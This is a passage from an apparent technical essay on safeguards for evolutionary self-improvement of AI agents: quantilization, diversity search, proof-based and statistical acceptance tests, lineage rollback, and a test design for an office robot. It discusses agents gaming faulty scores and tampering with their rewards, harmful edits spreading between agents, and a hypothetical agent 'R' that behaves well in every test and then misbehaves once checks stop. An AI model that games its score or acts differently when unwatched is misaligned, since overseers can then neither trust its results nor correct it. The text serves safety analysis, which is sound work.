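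In an evolutionary search, the base could be the variants that mutation produces from a trusted parent before any selection. If 1 in 10,000 variants exploits a loophole, as in the earlier example, picking at random from the top 1% selects a variant that exploits it at most 1% of the time, compared with about 86% for picking the top scorer from 20,000. However, the random pick scores lower on average. If scores are normally distributed, it averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 4.0 for the best of 20,000.

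*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and asks where a trusted distribution would come from. The bound depends heavily on that distribution. If 5% of the base variants were harmful, the limit for the top 1% would be 500%, so it would provide no guarantee.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when the guarantee holds. It divides true performance into the part the score measures and a hidden part it doesn't. If the hidden part can only lower performance, and lowers it by k on average in the base distribution, then it lowers a quantilizer's expected performance by at most k/q. When k and q are both 0.1, the expected loss is at most 1. No such limit exists if the hidden part can also raise performance without limit, because hidden benefits in some base actions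 can offset hidden disasters in others. The average over the base distribution then looks harmless, but the quantilizer may choose mostly disastrous actions.

Carey also compared quantilizers with methods that maximise a weighted sum of the score and similarity to human demonstrations. These methods can select an action that no demonstrator ever took, and the possible loss is then unlimited because the demonstrations give no information about how bad that action might be.

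His experiments used three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In one, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to hop. The quantilizers got better true results than full optimisation on all three tasks. But they clearly outperformed plain imitation only on the hopping task. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The results support weaker selection when the score is bad, but not the claim that quantilization usually improves on imitating people.

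Repeated selection is a serious obstacle for evolutionary search. If only the top half of each generation is copied, a lineage could become about a million times (2^20) as common after 20 generations as it would have been without selection. The quantilizer's bound applies to a single choice from a trusted distribution, and it grows with every round. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing the final variant at random from the top tenth does not help if an exploiting lineage already fills that tenth.

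*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers a related restriction, in which an AI system optimises less strongly when it chooses its own actions. It predicts that this would greatly reduce performance and probably not be worthwhile. I expect the same objection to be stronger for a long evolutionary search than for a short one.

### Keeping different kinds of solution

When the score is wrong, the intended behaviour may score lower than others, and an ordinary search will then discard it. In 2023, Nilsen and two colleagues tested whether a diverse population would preserve it, using two small grid worlds in which an agent could interfere with its own reward.

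In the first world, the agent earned a point per step for having a diamond in a goal area and lost one for each rock there. It could also visit squares that reversed these rewards. In the second, it watered tomato plants by walking over them, but one square made every plant look watered. A safety score, which the search did not use, counted only the reward the agent earned as intended.

The researchers compared an ordinary search for high reward with novelty search, which rewards only unusual behaviour, and with two quality-diversity methods. They ran each method ten times in each world, with a million evaluations per run. The ordinary search preserved no agents with high safety scores in any run. When the researchers described behaviour by task-relevant features, such as where the diamond and rocks ended up, both quality-diversity methods found the best intended solution to the diamond task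 in all ten runs. On the tomato task, these methods preserved agents that actually watered the plants but did not reliably find the best ones.

Generic descriptions, based only on the agent's movements, worked in many runs of the diamond task but failed on the tomato task. With one method, every agent in the final populations cheated. The agents took different routes to the square that made the plants look watered, so the search counted them as different kinds. Diversity preserved the intended behaviour only when the search could distinguish it from cheating, or when cheating was harder to learn.

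Diversity limits the damage when the first premise is false, because it keeps alternatives to the top scorer, but it does not make any of the five premises true. Somebody still has to identify the safe alternatives, because the highest scorers in these populations often cheated. The researchers showed that they could reach a safe agent by working down the ranking and discarding cheats, but they used the hidden safety score to recognise the cheats. A real team would have an imperfect check. If 90 cheats ranked above the first honest agent and the check caught each with an independent probability of 95%, the team would have only a 1% chance of rejecting all 90 (0.95^90).

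### Requiring a proof before each change

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the strictest condition for accepting a change. It contains a formal description of itself, its surroundings and its utility function, and must prove from that description that a rewrite is more useful than continuing to search. According to *Goedel Machines*, it can even change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is useful by its current one. If the description is accurate, the proof requirement supports the third premise, that the goal survives, and the fourth, that it still survives when systems design their successors.

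Such proofs are rarely available. For the waste-paper robot, the proof would need a mathematical model of the camera, the office and everything that might lie on its floor, along with a way to derive the behaviour of a network with perhaps millions of weights. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the model and the proof are hard to obtain for changes to complex learning systems. The world's randomness doesn't rule out a proof, since a proof can be about probabilities. A Gödel machine makes only the changes it can prove useful, so in practice it might never change.

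A proof would not repair the first premise either. If the utility function counted white objects in the bin, the machine could correctly prove that a rewrite would help it put more contracts in the bin.

### Requiring statistical evidence

Tests can replace proofs if the designers accept some risk of error, but the risk grows with the number of changes. Suppose each accepted change has an independent 1% chance of being harmful despite passing the tests. After 80 accepted changes, the chance that at least one is harmful is 55% (1 − 0.99^80). To keep that total at 5%, the designers would have to reduce the chance for each change to about 0.06%.

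Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine applies this reasoning to each attempt to replace the current system. It freezes the candidate, assigns the attempt a share of a total error allowance, and compares the candidate with the current system on fresh tests. It accepts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of a wrong acceptance within that share. Failed attempts use up their shares too. With a total allowance of 5% and a limit of 80 attempts, each attempt could receive 0.0625%. If the number of attempts is unknown, attempt k can receive 5%/[k(k + 1)], which gives 2.5% to the first and 0.83% to the second. Either way, the shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%.

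The guarantee requires fresh evidence, a fixed measure of success and a protected layer containing the evaluator and the record of the error allowance. It supports the third premise for whatever the tests measure. But as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot repair a badly specified objective or put a limit on rare catastrophic losses.

Strong evidence can require many comparisons. With a simple test that Wu and colleagues describe, about 7,200 paired comparisons give an 80% chance of accepting a real five-point improvement at an error level of 5%. An error level of 0.0625% requires about 12,700. Eighty attempts at the stricter level would take about a million comparisons, while the Darwin Gödel Machine tested each agent on at most 200 SWE-bench tasks. More efficient tests can reduce these numbers.

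In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, a program adjusted how it calculated integrals over 40 rounds. When it accepted changes after a quick check on eight tasks, it made at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the Statistical Gödel Machine, it made none. Its final success rate rose only from 75.8% to 77.7%, and it needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change separately at the 5% level, without limiting the total chance of error, also produced no errors and needed slightly fewer comparisons.

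The difference was clearer in simulated searches, where limiting the total error reduced the share of runs that accepted a non-improving change from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the errors this prevented were changes with no effect rather than harmful ones, and the stricter searches also missed more of the useful changes.

Gao and colleagues found the Statistical Gödel Machine too strict for their agents. One version accepted no changes, and another accepted three in 30 runs. Their own method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably worse, rather than the chance of accepting even one such change. On average, 2.78% of the changes TRUST accepted brought no improvement, compared with 45.59% for the greedy rule. Its final gains averaged 24.8 points, versus 23.6 for the greedy rule.

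TRUST's formal guarantee is a good tradeoff for performance but a poor one for a safety constraint, which a single bad change can remove. In these experiments, the guarantee allowed up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to reduce performance by ten points or more. It did not count smaller losses, which can add up to a large one.

A team can apply the stricter approach directly to safety by testing how often a variant does harm instead of how much it has improved. To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 tests without harm at the 5% significance level, or about 7,400 at the 0.0625% level.

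### Lineage records and rollback

Even careful tests will miss some harmful changes, so designers need a way to undo them. For each variant, they can store its parent, the edit that produced it, its scores and the evaluator version that produced them. If P's constraint disappeared in generation 30, the team could restore its ancestor from generation 29. This supports the third premise if the stored copy is sound, but an exact copy also preserves any error in the goal, as η-locking does in Harris's model.

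If the team discovers the loss in generation 80, rolling back to the ancestor discards 50 generations of improvements. The team could instead put the constraint back into the latest agents, but their code may now depend on its absence. Wu and colleagues point out that restoring a saved version does not recover the resources already used or the opportunities another path would have offered.

The bad change may also have spread beyond its own lineage. If an agent writes a note saying that asking people about handwriting wastes time, and other agents copy the note into their memories, deleting the first agent leaves the copies in place. Blocking one harmful act also does not show that its cause is gone. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether developers can repair the descendants of a bad update, or whether the problem returns once the agent starts adapting again.

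If the team restarts from a clean ancestor but keeps the same scoring method, the search may well find the same exploit again. Restoring an earlier agent from the archive also cannot bring back a shredded contract, retract an email or recall a copy of the agent that has reached another computer.

### A design for a modest search

The safeguards work better together because some cover situations that others miss. Suppose the waste-paper team starts from P, wants a faster robot and can simulate a few hundred variants. It might use the following rules.

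| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Variation | Mutation can change the planner and the driving code, but not the recogniser, the handwriting constraint or the evaluator. Variants run in simulation without network access. |
| Entry | Each variant faces 500 new scenes containing papers worth keeping. The simulator tracks every sheet, and one destroyed or hidden document excludes the variant. |
| Selection | The search scores the remaining variants on speed. It picks parents at random from the top quarter of two groups, agents that ask people often and agents that ask rarely. |
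| Confirmation | The team makes at most ten attempts to replace the current robot. Each candidate must handle 5,300 new scenes without a failure, some of them with several robots at once. |
| Review | A person reads every edit that separates the candidate from the current robot. The team keeps all variants, including the rejected ones. |
| Trial | The accepted robot works in one office and puts paper in a tray, which a person checks before emptying. Customer renewals have no effect on which robots become parents. |

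A candidate that fails in 1 scene in 1,000 has about a 0.5% chance of getting through 5,300 scenes (0.999^5,300). Over ten attempts, the chance of accepting any candidate that bad is therefore at most about 5%. The rule also rejects many good candidates. One that fails only once in 10,000 scenes has a 41% chance of failing the confirmation test. The team can tolerate this because simulated scenes run quickly. On physical robots, the same test might take months.

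A robot that passes may still make mistakes. If it handles 20 papers worth keeping each working day and loses slightly fewer than 1 in 1,000, it will lose one about every ten weeks. The tray makes most of these losses reversible, which the simulation cannot do.

The 5% figure applies only to scenes like those the simulator generates. A real office may contain a kind of document that nobody thought to include, or lighting that confuses the frozen recogniser. The rules also depend on managers stopping after a failed confirmation, even when a competitor is about to release a faster robot.

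The design offers less protection against R. R's goal is less likely to enter the lineage unnoticed because the team starts from P, makes at most ten replacements and reads every edit. But if it does enter, R could pass the entry and confirmation tests, work perfectly throughout the office trial and go to its charging dock once the team stopped checking the tray.
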